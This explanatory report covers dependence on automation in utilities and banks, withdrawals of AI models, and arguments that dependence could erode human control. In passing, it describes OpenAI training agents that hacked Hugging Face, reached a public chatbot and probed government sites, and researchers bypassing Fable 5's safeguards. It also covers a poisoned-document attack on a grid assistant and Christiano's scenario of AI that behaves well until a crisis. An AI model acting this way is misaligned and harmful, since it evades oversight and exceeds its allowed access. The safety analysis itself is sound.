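The bias toward trusting automation is hard to train away because the habit behind it usually works. If an alarm catches 99 faults in 100, checking every gauge by hand is nearly always wasted effort. An operator who stops checking will look efficient for years, then miss a fault that the alarm also misses.

About two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. So people who say they distrust AI don't necessarily check its output. Distrust also doesn't protect an operator who has no time to check, or no other source of information.

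### The stalled taxis in San Francisco

Automation failed in an unusually public way in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 customers, roughly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing and blocked the traffic behind them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next day.

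Waymo explained a few days later that it programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a request for staff at a remote centre to confirm its assessment of the situation, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind.

A queue of cars waiting for help grows quickly. If ten people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can handle 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour, and the next car to ask will wait 15 minutes. Each stationary car also holds up others, which may then need help too.

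Waymo had adopted the human check as a safety measure when it had fewer cars, and the check became the bottleneck. To fix this, the company gave the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less help. Spain's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the reactors that grid staff had to switch by hand.

The failure did not visibly put passengers off, but the public figures are too coarse to be sure. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas, up from about 250,000 the previous spring. But an investor's letter had already put the number at 450,000 in early December, before the power cut, so these totals don't show whether ridership rose or fell afterwards, either overall or in San Francisco.

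State regulators looked into the incident but let the service continue. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to do so. The law would have been useful in December, but it was not a response to the stalled taxis, because lawmakers had passed it in 2024.

The taxis' safety record was a good argument for letting them back on the road. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who worked for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. They estimated that the taxis had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 39 to 99 percent. Even a 39 percent reduction would justify many blocked junctions, provided that the cars don't block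 an ambulance.

### What automatic switches save

Some of the best-documented benefits of automating a public service come from Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the electricity company, EPB, installed about 1,200 automatic switches on its local power lines in the early 2010s.

When a tree falls on an ordinary power line, a breaker cuts off everybody along it, and a crew has to drive out and find the damage. In Chattanooga, the switches measure the current along the line and communicate with each other. The two nearest the damage open to isolate it, and others then close to bring in power from a neighbouring line, often restoring electricity within seconds to customers beyond the fallen tree. Only those on the damaged section have to wait for the crew.

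The US Department of Energy (2016) reported that the average EPB customer's time without power fell from about 112 minutes a year to about 62. For roughly 170,000 customers, that adds up to about 140,000 fewer hours without power a year. Milder weather may account for some of the improvement. But EPB estimated that automatic switching cut the number of customers who lost power for long in a July 2012 storm from 80,000 to under 40,000.

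We can also estimate from these figures that if EPB turned off the switches' automatic functions and sent crews instead, its customers would be without power for nearly an hour more each year. That would be annoying, and occasionally dangerous for somebody with medical equipment at home, but the city managed with it before. The estimate assumes that EPB still has as many crews as it had then.

Chattanooga therefore needs its switches much less than its protective relays, whose work nobody could do by hand. The claim that a city "needs its automated grid" may refer to either, but the need for relays does not justify accepting a risk that comes only from the switches.

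### From need to acceptable risk

The engineer Chauncey Starr made the best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as skiing, flying and using electricity with their benefits. He assumed that society had reached a tolerable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so the risks people already lived with could guide decisions about new ones.

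Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies, and respondents thought most were riskier than they should be. The sample was small and drawn largely from one civic organisation, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to say that the world should be safer. But the result shows a flaw in Starr's assumption. People may put up with a risk because nobody has offered them a safer version, or because they don't know about the risk.

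Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefit. People connected to a town's water supply have no choice about its risks, so even by Starr's method, their tolerance of the dangers of skiing, which is voluntary, would not justify a similar danger in their tap water.

Need is also the wrong measure for most decisions. It shows that a service is better than nothing, but utilities and regulators are usually choosing between ways of running it. If piped water is worth $1,000 a year to a household, for example, that figure doesn't help the town decide whether to leave its pump controller open to the internet or put it behind a secure gateway.

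| Invented choice | Value of the water | Cost of the gateway | Expected harm from attacks | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No piped water | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Controller open to the internet | $1,000 | $0 | $20 | $980 |
| Controller behind a gateway | $1,000 | $5 | $2 | $993 |

The household would much rather have the exposed controller than no water, so its need far outweighs its fear. The exposed controller is still a bad choice, because a $5 gateway would prevent $18 of harm. This would be true however valuable the water was. Similarly, when users protest the withdrawal of an AI model, they show that they value it, but its makers may still have been able to make it safer.

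Members of the public seem to want the benefits of AI and to think they could have them at a lower risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. In the European Commission's *Children’s protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026), 80 percent of respondents wanted careful regulation of AI even if it constrained developers. Respondents may underestimate the cost of these precautions, which neither question included.

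The people who benefit from automated services are often not the ones in danger. A passenger in a driverless taxi chose to ride in it and can get out, but the bus passengers stuck behind it had no say. They may still benefit if the taxis hit fewer pedestrians. The ABC poll found a similar division over the data centres that run AI. About two-thirds of Americans opposed building more of them, and 72 percent opposed one in their own community, where residents would hear the noise even though the centre's users could be anywhere.

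Money can settle some of these conflicts. TSB refunded customers who lost money to fraud after its failed move to a new computer system, so the bank and its owner bore much of the cost of their own decision. But a refund can't make up for the harm to someone whose breathing machine stops in a power cut. For that person, even a very reliable grid may be too risky without a backup battery, however much the grid benefits millions of other people.

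Automated services are easiest to refuse when an alternative exists. An American who distrusts chatbots can do without them, as half the population does. A bank customer can open a second account at another bank, though both banks may rent computers from the same supplier. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026) reports that 82 percent of EU citizens want to depend less on technology from outside the EU, but few of them could do that on their own. Water customers have even less choice. A Braham resident who disliked how the city ran its pumps in 2026 could complain to the council, dig a well or move.

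## AI in utilities and banks, and what happens when an AI model is withdrawn

Most of the automation described so far follows rules that an engineer wrote down, such as starting a pump when the water in a tank falls to a certain level. Utilities and banks also use machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples. A water company can train a model on years of pump readings to estimate which pump will fail next, without anyone having to write down the signs of a failing pump.

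In 2026, AI models in utilities and banks mostly predict and advise, and people or ordinary automation do the rest. If such a model stops, the company loses the model's advice but can usually keep the service running.

### What AI does at a utility

Electricity companies were already using neural networks, a kind of machine learning, to forecast demand in the 1990s. The model uses the weather forecast, the day of the week and recent demand to predict how much electricity people will use in each hour of the next day. Other software uses this prediction to schedule power stations, and dispatchers correct for errors in the forecast during the day.

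Losing a forecasting model would raise a grid operator's costs long before it caused blackouts. Suppose an operator expects demand of 30,000 megawatts and its model is usually accurate to within 2 percent, so the operator keeps 600 megawatts of generation in reserve. Without the model, staff could start from demand on the same day last week and adjust it for the weather. If that method is only accurate to within 5 percent, they need 1,500 megawatts in reserve. The extra 900 megawatts are expensive, but customers still have electricity as long as there are enough power stations to provide the larger reserve.

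Models that predict equipment faults also leave the decision to people. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by nine agencies from seven countries, gives the fictional example of a model that warns of generator failures 30 days in advance. The risk the agencies list is that the company replaces equipment too early. The model could also miss a failure, but the company would be no worse off than without the model if technicians still inspected the generator. A company that trusts its model may be tempted to cut those inspections.

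According to CISA and its partners, some modern programmable logic controllers, which act directly on equipment, run small trained models that detect unusual readings, balance loads or keep a machine in a safe state. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are typically used in company offices for planning and paperwork. The agencies say that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. They also warn that AI may be too slow for some control work, so a chatbot is very unlikely to replace a protective relay.

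The agencies' list includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where a utility could use AI but not how many utilities do. Some utilities may not know whether they have AI, because manufacturers now build it into some industrial devices. These devices may need an internet connection to work, and after the July 2026 attacks, a town would have good reason to ask about that before buying one. The agencies advise utilities to require that suppliers disclose any AI in a product and let the operator turn it off.

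### What AI does at a bank

Fraud screening is the clearest case of a model acting without a person's approval. The model scores each card payment by amount, location and the customer's habits, and the bank's software refuses or holds the payment if the score is too high. Nobody could do this by hand while the customer waits at the till. An analyst may review the payment later, especially if the customer complains.

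Suppose 500 of the hypothetical bank's 5 million daily payments are fraudulent. A model that catches 90 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags one honest payment in 1,000 would flag 450 frauds and about 5,000 honest payments. Eleven of every twelve flagged payments would be honest. Analysts who spent five minutes on each flagged payment would need about 450 hours a day, the work of nearly 60 people.

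If the bank turned the model off, those analysts could not check all 5 million payments. The bank would probably use fixed rules, such as refusing foreign payments above a certain sum, and accept more fraud or more angry customers until the model was back in use.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA, found that 86 percent of 196 firms used AI, up from 75 percent in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the mix of firms and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024, and that most of the detailed results come from 105 firms that answered the full survey.

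Of those 105 firms, 80 percent had deployed AI agents. An agent is a model that can use other software, for instance to look up a record or send a message, and choose its next step based on the result. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. Most agents make recommendations and leave people to decide whether to carry them out, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10 percent of firms expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

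JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

Figures from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, seem very different. According to CIO Dive, the group found agents at 62 percent of financial firms, and 93 percent of those firms gave the agents autonomy. Both surveys could be right, because an agent that sorts emails without asking permission has some autonomy, but not much. The regulators' survey is more informative about payments because it covers particular actions, but firms answering their own regulator have a reason to sound careful.

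The 2 percent figure also leaves out software that acts alone but isn't an agent, such as a fraud model that refuses a payment. In the regulators' previous survey, 55 percent of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

AI can affect payments even at a bank that never lets an agent handle them, because firms use agents to help write software. Operations and computing account for about 31 percent of the AI systems in the 2026 survey. An FBI official blamed Chase's November failure on a new software release, so a mistake in code written with AI could stop payments. Having a person approve each release may not prevent this, since people also approved TSB's new system before it failed.

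Customer service is another common use. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* expects AI to give customers faster and more personal help, though this is a hope and not a measured result. A bank that relies on this and cuts its call centre staff would find its chatbot hard to give up. If the chatbot answers 60,000 questions a day and the remaining staff can answer 20,000, a fault in the chatbot would cause phone queues like those TSB's customers faced in 2018.

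### What learned models add to ordinary automation

An engineer can read the program in a pump controller and work out what it will do at every water level. A trained model's rules are stored in thousands or billions of numbers that nobody can read this way, so engineers learn how it behaves mainly by testing it. They can easily miss how it behaves in conditions that were absent from both the training and the tests.

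Conditions also change after testing. A model that learned a town's water demand while a brewery was open will overestimate demand once the brewery closes. CISA and its partners call this gradual loss of accuracy "drift". Language models can also invent plausible but false information. Their developers usually add some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

Engineers can limit the harm without understanding the model. If a model chooses the chlorine dose, a simple fixed program can reject any dose outside a safe range, a protection that Oldsmar's control system lacked. But this catches only extreme mistakes, because a dose can be within the range and still be wrong for that day's water.

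Many firms also get their AI from the same few suppliers. In the British survey, outside companies supplied 39 percent of AI systems and 53 percent of those that mattered most to the firms. Three companies accounted for 79 percent of the reported relationships with cloud and computing suppliers, and three accounted for 54 percent of those with model suppliers. For the most important outside systems, 81 percent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that only 24 percent said they understood their outside systems in depth.

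Airlines knew immediately that something was wrong when CrowdStrike's update crashed their computers. A shared AI model can fail less visibly. If ten banks use the same model to identify suspicious payments, all ten may make the same mistake while their computers appear to be working. A customer whose bank wrongly blocks a payment could then find it blocked at the next bank too.

Trading agents could also all buy or sell at once because they respond to similar information. The Bank of England is simulating this kind of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that in a separate simulation by researchers at the Wharton business school, trading programs that never communicated could still manipulate prices by reacting to each other. Simulations like these show what could happen in a market, but not how likely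 it is.

Agents can also carry a mistake from one system into another. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *SoK* with an invented grid company whose AI assistant reads engineering manuals, fault reports and suppliers' notices. An attacker harms the grid by altering one of those sources, without breaking into the grid's controls. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe, and a tired operator accepts it. Other tools reuse the same false information, which slows the repair.

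The grid company in this story could check the recommendation with contingency analysis, the ordinary software that calculates which lines would overload. That would protect the company only if the software doesn't use the same altered document. If the assistant were an agent that could operate the switches itself, the company would also lose its last chance for a person to notice the mistake.

### What the rules require

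The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. It advises utilities to ask whether simpler technology would do the job, and to limit AI's control of equipment unless a person is involved. It says utilities should send data out to a model rather than give the model a permanent connection into the control network, and should decide in advance how poor a model's output must become before the system goes back to working without AI. The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, so they need practice.

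The best part of this advice is that the fallback doesn't have to be a person. If a model that adjusts pump pressure behaves oddly, the controller can return to a fixed set point and keep running. An AI model is therefore often much easier to withdraw than the ordinary automation underneath it, as long as the utility hasn't removed that automation to save money.

Human approval is a less dependable safeguard. During San Francisco's power cut, Waymo's remote staff could not answer every request from its taxis. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of a global survey, quotes the survey's claim that traditional manual oversight doesn't suit AI in finance, partly because errors become harder to detect as decisions become more automated. Approval works best when there are few decisions and the person approving them has another source of information.

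The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component protects people or equipment; one example is a system that monitors water pressure. A model that only forecasts demand would probably not count. The Act also classes AI that scores people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but makes an exception for AI that detects fraud.

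Under the Act, companies that make high-risk systems must manage the systems' risks, test their accuracy, keep records and design them so that people can oversee them. Utilities must assign competent staff to oversee the systems, and those staff should be aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them until 2 December 2027, largely because the detailed technical standards were not ready. Systems already on the market by then will be mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. A utility could therefore install a model in early 2027 and run it for years without meeting the full requirements.

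The Act requires a way for people to interrupt a high-risk system and bring it to a safe state. For a water pump, the safe state may be off, which protects the pump but can leave people without water. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but being able to stop a system does not ensure that the water supply continues afterwards.

Britain has so far relied on its existing financial rules. In October 2026 the FCA said that firms should stress-test their AI, keep fallback options and know how much they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Firms will also have to report significant AI failures and near misses. Reports of near misses are especially useful because regulators can learn about a common weakness before customers lose anything.

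### Four withdrawals at two AI companies

Utilities and banks rarely announce that they have switched off a model, so the best-documented withdrawals involve general-purpose AI.

| Withdrawal | Who decided | Who lost access | Main substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users | GPT-5 | Returned to paying users within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT users who still chose it | Newer GPT-5 models | Remained withdrawn |
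| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | US government | All its customers | Older Claude models | Returned after 19 days |
| Work with OpenAI's most capable models, September 2026 | OpenAI | Mainly its own researchers | Less capable models | Resumed on 1 October |

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older GPT-4o from its chatbot, ChatGPT, at the same time. It expected users to prefer the new model, but many complained, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o's answers and others because they had become attached to its warm manner. GPT-5 was better at most measurable tasks, so these users had not lost much capability. But subscribers could cancel, and OpenAI soon gave them GPT-4o back.

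OpenAI removed GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, but this time the company did not change its mind. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, which is several hundred thousand people out of several hundred million. This figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because free users could not choose it and paying users had to select it from a menu.

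By February OpenAI had given users time to compare the old model with the new ones and had made the new ones friendlier, which probably made the second withdrawal easier. We can learn little about businesses from either withdrawal, because those that had built GPT-4o into their own software could keep using it for the time being.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later because of a US government order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5.21 pm on a Friday. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check nationality quickly, so it cut off all users.

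The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify weaknesses in software. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that other public models could find the same weaknesses, and that applying this standard across the industry would halt new releases. Anthropic had an interest in this argument because it was losing business, but it named the other models, which outsiders could test.

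The suspension lasted until the government lifted its controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had added a filter that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these go to an older model instead. Access returned on 1 July, but businesses that used Fable 5 through the large cloud platforms had to wait longer (McCann, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

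This is good evidence that a government can withdraw a very popular model within hours. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the case shows little about the harm of withdrawing a model that people depend on, because customers had used Fable 5 for three days at most and Anthropic's other models kept working. The same order would have done much more harm to a bank that had spent three years building its customer service around Fable 5. A bank outside the United States would also have had no say in the government that issued the order.

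The suspension of Mythos 5 may have been more serious for the few organisations that had it. Anthropic had given them the model, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to find and repair weaknesses in software. The company says no other model was as good at this. Attackers were also using AI, as with the script for Siemens controllers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in July that recent advances in AI had increased cyber risks to the financial system. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

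### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's withdrawals in the summer and autumn of 2026 affected its own research more than its customers. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that meeting stricter security requirements caused significant costs and delays.

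On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training reached a public chatbot, although the company had meant to keep it off the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool-using work with its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for further weaknesses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* also links the pause to other incidents and reports that it was the company's second in three months.

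OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had said it would not resume training the model involved. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* adds that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models, which suggests that the pause had not affected most customers.

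OpenAI twice delayed valuable work, even though it competes with other companies to release models first. But it decided for itself when the work was safe to resume. Earlier in the year, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had corrected all the weaknesses that affected its main safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings in October.

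Research is also unusually easy to postpone. A researcher can run an experiment in October instead of September, at some cost to the company, but a household can't go eleven days without water.

### What a harder test would involve

None of these withdrawals removed a model that was running a water, power or payment system. Most people affected could switch to a similar model from the same company, often without leaving the page they were on. A bank or utility that had built its own tools around a model would have to do more work to switch.

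Suppose a bank has 200 tools built on one model, and the supplier withdraws it but offers a replacement the same day. The new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so staff have to test each tool again. If each tool takes one person 10 working days and the bank has 40 qualified people, testing takes ten weeks. By the time a suspension like Fable 5's ended, they would have finished about a quarter of the tools. They could test the fraud and payments tools first and leave less urgent ones, such as a tool that summarises meetings, until last.

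Banks can make the switch easier in advance. In September 2026 the Bank of England and the FCA published papers on using AI for cyber defence. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that a separate layer of software between a firm's tools and the model can make it easier to change suppliers. The layer handles the connection, but staff still have to test the new model. Lewis Silkin reports that many firms in the British survey described their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

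Most utilities could run a better test than any of these withdrawals, because they can choose when to run it. A grid operator could forecast demand with both its old method and the model for a month and compare the errors, without relying on either one alone. A water company could switch off its leak-finding model for a week in spring, when a missed leak would waste some water but not cut off anyone's supply, and see whether its crews can still find leaks by listening to the pipes.

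## Whether dependence can lead to a loss of human control

A water company controls its leak-finding model if it can switch the model off for a week and still find leaks. Another company might have the same right to switch its model off but no longer employ anyone who can find leaks without it. If banks, power companies and governments all became this dependent on automated systems, people might be unable to stop the ones that were harming them.

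No country has yet lost control of its water, money or electricity to a machine, so nobody can study such a case directly. But there is evidence about some of the steps in the argument that dependence could lead to a loss of control.

### The argument in steps

Versions of the argument differ, but most include these five steps:

1. Competition rewards delegation. A company that hands work to an automated system cuts its costs, and its rivals have to do the same or lose customers.
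2. The old way of working decays. Companies stop paying for staff and equipment they seldom use, and the remaining staff forget how to do the work.
3. The withdrawal cost rises. This is the loss people would bear if they switched the system off before a replacement was ready.
4. People keep formal control, because the law still lets them stop the system. They lose effective control, because stopping it would do more harm than they can accept.
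5. The system serves the wrong ends, and nobody corrects it.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on the dangers of AI, describes how people could lose control through a long series of choices that each make sense on their own, a process it calls "enfeeblement". Every task that people hand over makes it slightly harder for them to act without the machine, which gives them a reason to hand over the next one.

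Competition does not always reward carelessness, though. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely skip safety tests, because regulators would refuse to approve the drug and injured patients would sue. A regulator could require every bank to keep a fallback, so that no bank would gain an advantage by dropping it.

The first four steps could all be true without anybody being harmed. A system that people were unable to give up could serve them well for centuries, and they might not mind depending on it. The fifth step needs a separate explanation of why the system would serve the wrong ends, and writers who have made the argument give different explanations.

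### Who has made the argument

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, made an early version of this argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He worried mainly about speed. He argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to interfere before it has finished, they had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. Wiener therefore didn't need the first three steps to conclude that people could lose effective control. Spain's grid operators had a similar problem in 2025, when they had 22 seconds to act.

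The best-known account of how dependence could lead to a loss of human control comes from Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted him at length in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). In the passage, people gradually let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The passage gives no evidence that this will happen. Joy condemned Kaczynski's crimes but thought the reasoning deserved an answer.

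In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how AI systems might come to pursue the wrong goals. It is easier to train a system to improve something we can measure than something we care about. If a police force trained one to reduce reported crime, the system might discourage people from reporting crimes because that worked better than preventing them. The figures would look good for years. Christiano also described a more sudden failure, in which AI systems that had learned to seek influence behaved well until a crisis such as a war or natural disaster. Many might then fail together, when people needed them most.

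*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies the argument to whole institutions. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to give some weight to what people want. If AI did most of the work, they would need people less and might gradually stop serving them. This could happen without a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

Kaczynski feared that people would become too dependent on machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will no longer need people enough. Either could happen without the other. For example, a town might depend completely on automatic pumps while its council still depended on voters, who could make it replace the pumps' software.

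*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes one way dependence could lead to a loss of human control. AI becomes good at many jobs, businesses use it widely, people lose their work, and they can no longer afford what they need. Chin gives the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 as a historical precedent. Trading programs reacted to one very large sale and to each other, and American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and recovered, all within half an hour. Automated trading had spread over several years before it produced this sudden failure.

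Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their life or autonomy in the crash, which makes it a weak precedent for losing control. An automatic five-second pause in one market helped to stop the fall. People had little control over prices for part of an afternoon, but they could still change the rules, and regulators later limited how far a share price could move within a few minutes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critic's paper, notes that the gradual scenarios all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Most AI in banks and utilities still advises people who do the work themselves, so if progress stalled, people might keep much of that work and the skills it requires.

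### What it costs to switch a system off

The third and fourth steps are easier to judge with numbers. Suppose an automated system runs a service worth 10 million a day, in any currency, and would take 30 days to replace. Its owner discovers a flaw that has a 10 percent chance of doing 1 billion of harm before a replacement is ready. The expected harm from leaving the system on is 100 million. The cost of switching it off is

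Withdrawal cost = value per day × days to replace × share the fallback can't carry

If the fallback can provide 80 percent of the service, this comes to 10 million × 30 × 0.2, or 60 million. If it can provide only 20 percent, the result is 240 million.

| Share the fallback carries | Cost of switching off | Choice at a 10 percent chance of harm | Chance of harm that would justify switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
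| 80 percent | 60 million | Switch off | Above 6 percent |
| 67 percent | 100 million | Either | Above 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 240 million | Keep running | Above 24 percent |
| None | 300 million | Keep running | Above 30 percent |

The system is equally dangerous in every row. The owner switches it off when the fallback is good. When the fallback is poor, the owner leaves it on and accepts the risk, which is the right choice on these figures. If anyone made a mistake, it was probably letting the fallback shrink years earlier.

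Letting the fallback crews go may not even have looked like a mistake at the time. When a flaw like this appears, having a good fallback rather than a poor one reduces the owner's expected loss from 100 million to 60 million. If such a flaw appears once in 20 years, that saves an average of 2 million a year. If keeping crews ready costs 3 million a year, the owner would save money by letting them go, unless they were also useful in ordinary breakdowns.

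The owner may also bear only part of the harm. Suppose a company would lose the full value of the service while it was off, but would have to pay for only a quarter of the 1 billion in harm. Its expected loss from leaving the system on is then 25 million, which is less than the 60 million it would lose by switching it off. So the company keeps the system running even with a good fallback, although the public would want it switched off. Making companies pay for the harm they cause can therefore matter as much as making them keep a fallback.

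These results rest on several assumptions, most importantly that the harm would come within the 30 days. The calculation therefore fits a sudden emergency much better than a risk spread over a longer period. If the 10 percent chance were spread evenly over a year, the expected harm while the owner waited for a replacement would be only about 8 million. The owner should then keep the system running and replace it as soon as possible, whatever the fallback.

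It also assumes that switching the system off removes all the danger, that each day without the service does the same harm, and that the owner cares only about averages. Outages often do more harm per day as they go on, which would raise the 240 million. But a government might willingly pay 240 million to avoid a small chance of a disaster that would kill people.

Finally, the owner has to know that the chance of harm is 10 percent, but experts might put it anywhere between 2 and 30 percent. With a fallback that carries 20 percent of the service, that range could justify either decision, and people whose income depends on the system will tend to argue for the lower figures.

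Even in the worst case in the table, the owner can replace the system after 30 days. People would lose control permanently only if they couldn't build a replacement, perhaps because nobody understood the work well enough any more. If withdrawing a system is very disruptive, a bad month is likely, but that disruption doesn't by itself cause a permanent loss of control.

### Formal and effective control

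Governments have already faced something they had the right to end but couldn't tolerate losing, though it was a type of company rather than a machine. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008 without a rescue. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG. Officials had the legal right to let AIG fail, but they didn't think the country could withstand another failure.

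Regulators then required the largest banks to plan for how the authorities could close them without a panic. Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse when the bank ran into trouble in March 2023, but Swiss officials decided that using it was too risky and arranged for a rival bank, UBS, to take Credit Suisse over. The plan had not given them effective control, though they did find another way to deal with the bank.

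Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the same problem with AI. An organisation can keep its legal authority over a system, and even physical access to the machine, but find it harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They regard this as possible but not inevitable, since independent fallbacks, experienced staff and tested procedures all make it easier to stop the system. The important question, in their view, is whether people could in practice take back a task they had delegated.

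They also distinguish between stopping a machine and stopping the process it belongs to. If a bank's fraud model wrongly marks a customer as a criminal and the bank passes this on to other banks, switching off the model won't clear the customer's name. Somebody has to find out where the information went and have the authority to correct it there, which the bank may be unable to do even if it can switch off the model.

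Effective control also comes in degrees. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that it depends on who sets the goals and at what level. By this definition, an operator who lets software choose when each pump runs has given up some control over the pumps. But the town may have gained control over its water supply if the taps now run dry less often. Automation can therefore increase people's control over what they care about while reducing their control over the details.

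Under the same definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. During the 2025 blackout, nobody in Spain or Portugal could reliably keep the lights on, and no software had taken charge. Chin and colleagues argue that AI could cause this kind of loss through disruption alone, without being anywhere near superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. For services such as water and electricity, this seems a much more likely result of dependence than a machine ruling over people.

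### Do people lose the skills?

The second step depends partly on whether people forget how to do work that a machine has taken over. The classic account of why they might is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She was writing about factories and aircraft in which machines did the routine work and people took over when something went wrong.

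Bainbridge argued that an expert operator who spends years watching a machine do the job gradually becomes inexperienced. An experienced operator can move an industrial process to a new setting smoothly in a few steps, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. When the operator has to take over from the machine, something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than normal.

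The operator also lacks up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency doesn't have that time. Operators can't keep their knowledge current by watching a screen all day, because experiments had shown that when little happens on it, people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour.

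She added two warnings that concern dependence more directly. The people watching the new machines had learned by doing the work themselves, and the next generation would not have that experience. Companies might also have to spend the most on training operators for the most reliable systems, where training seemed least necessary, because those operators would get so little practice on the job.

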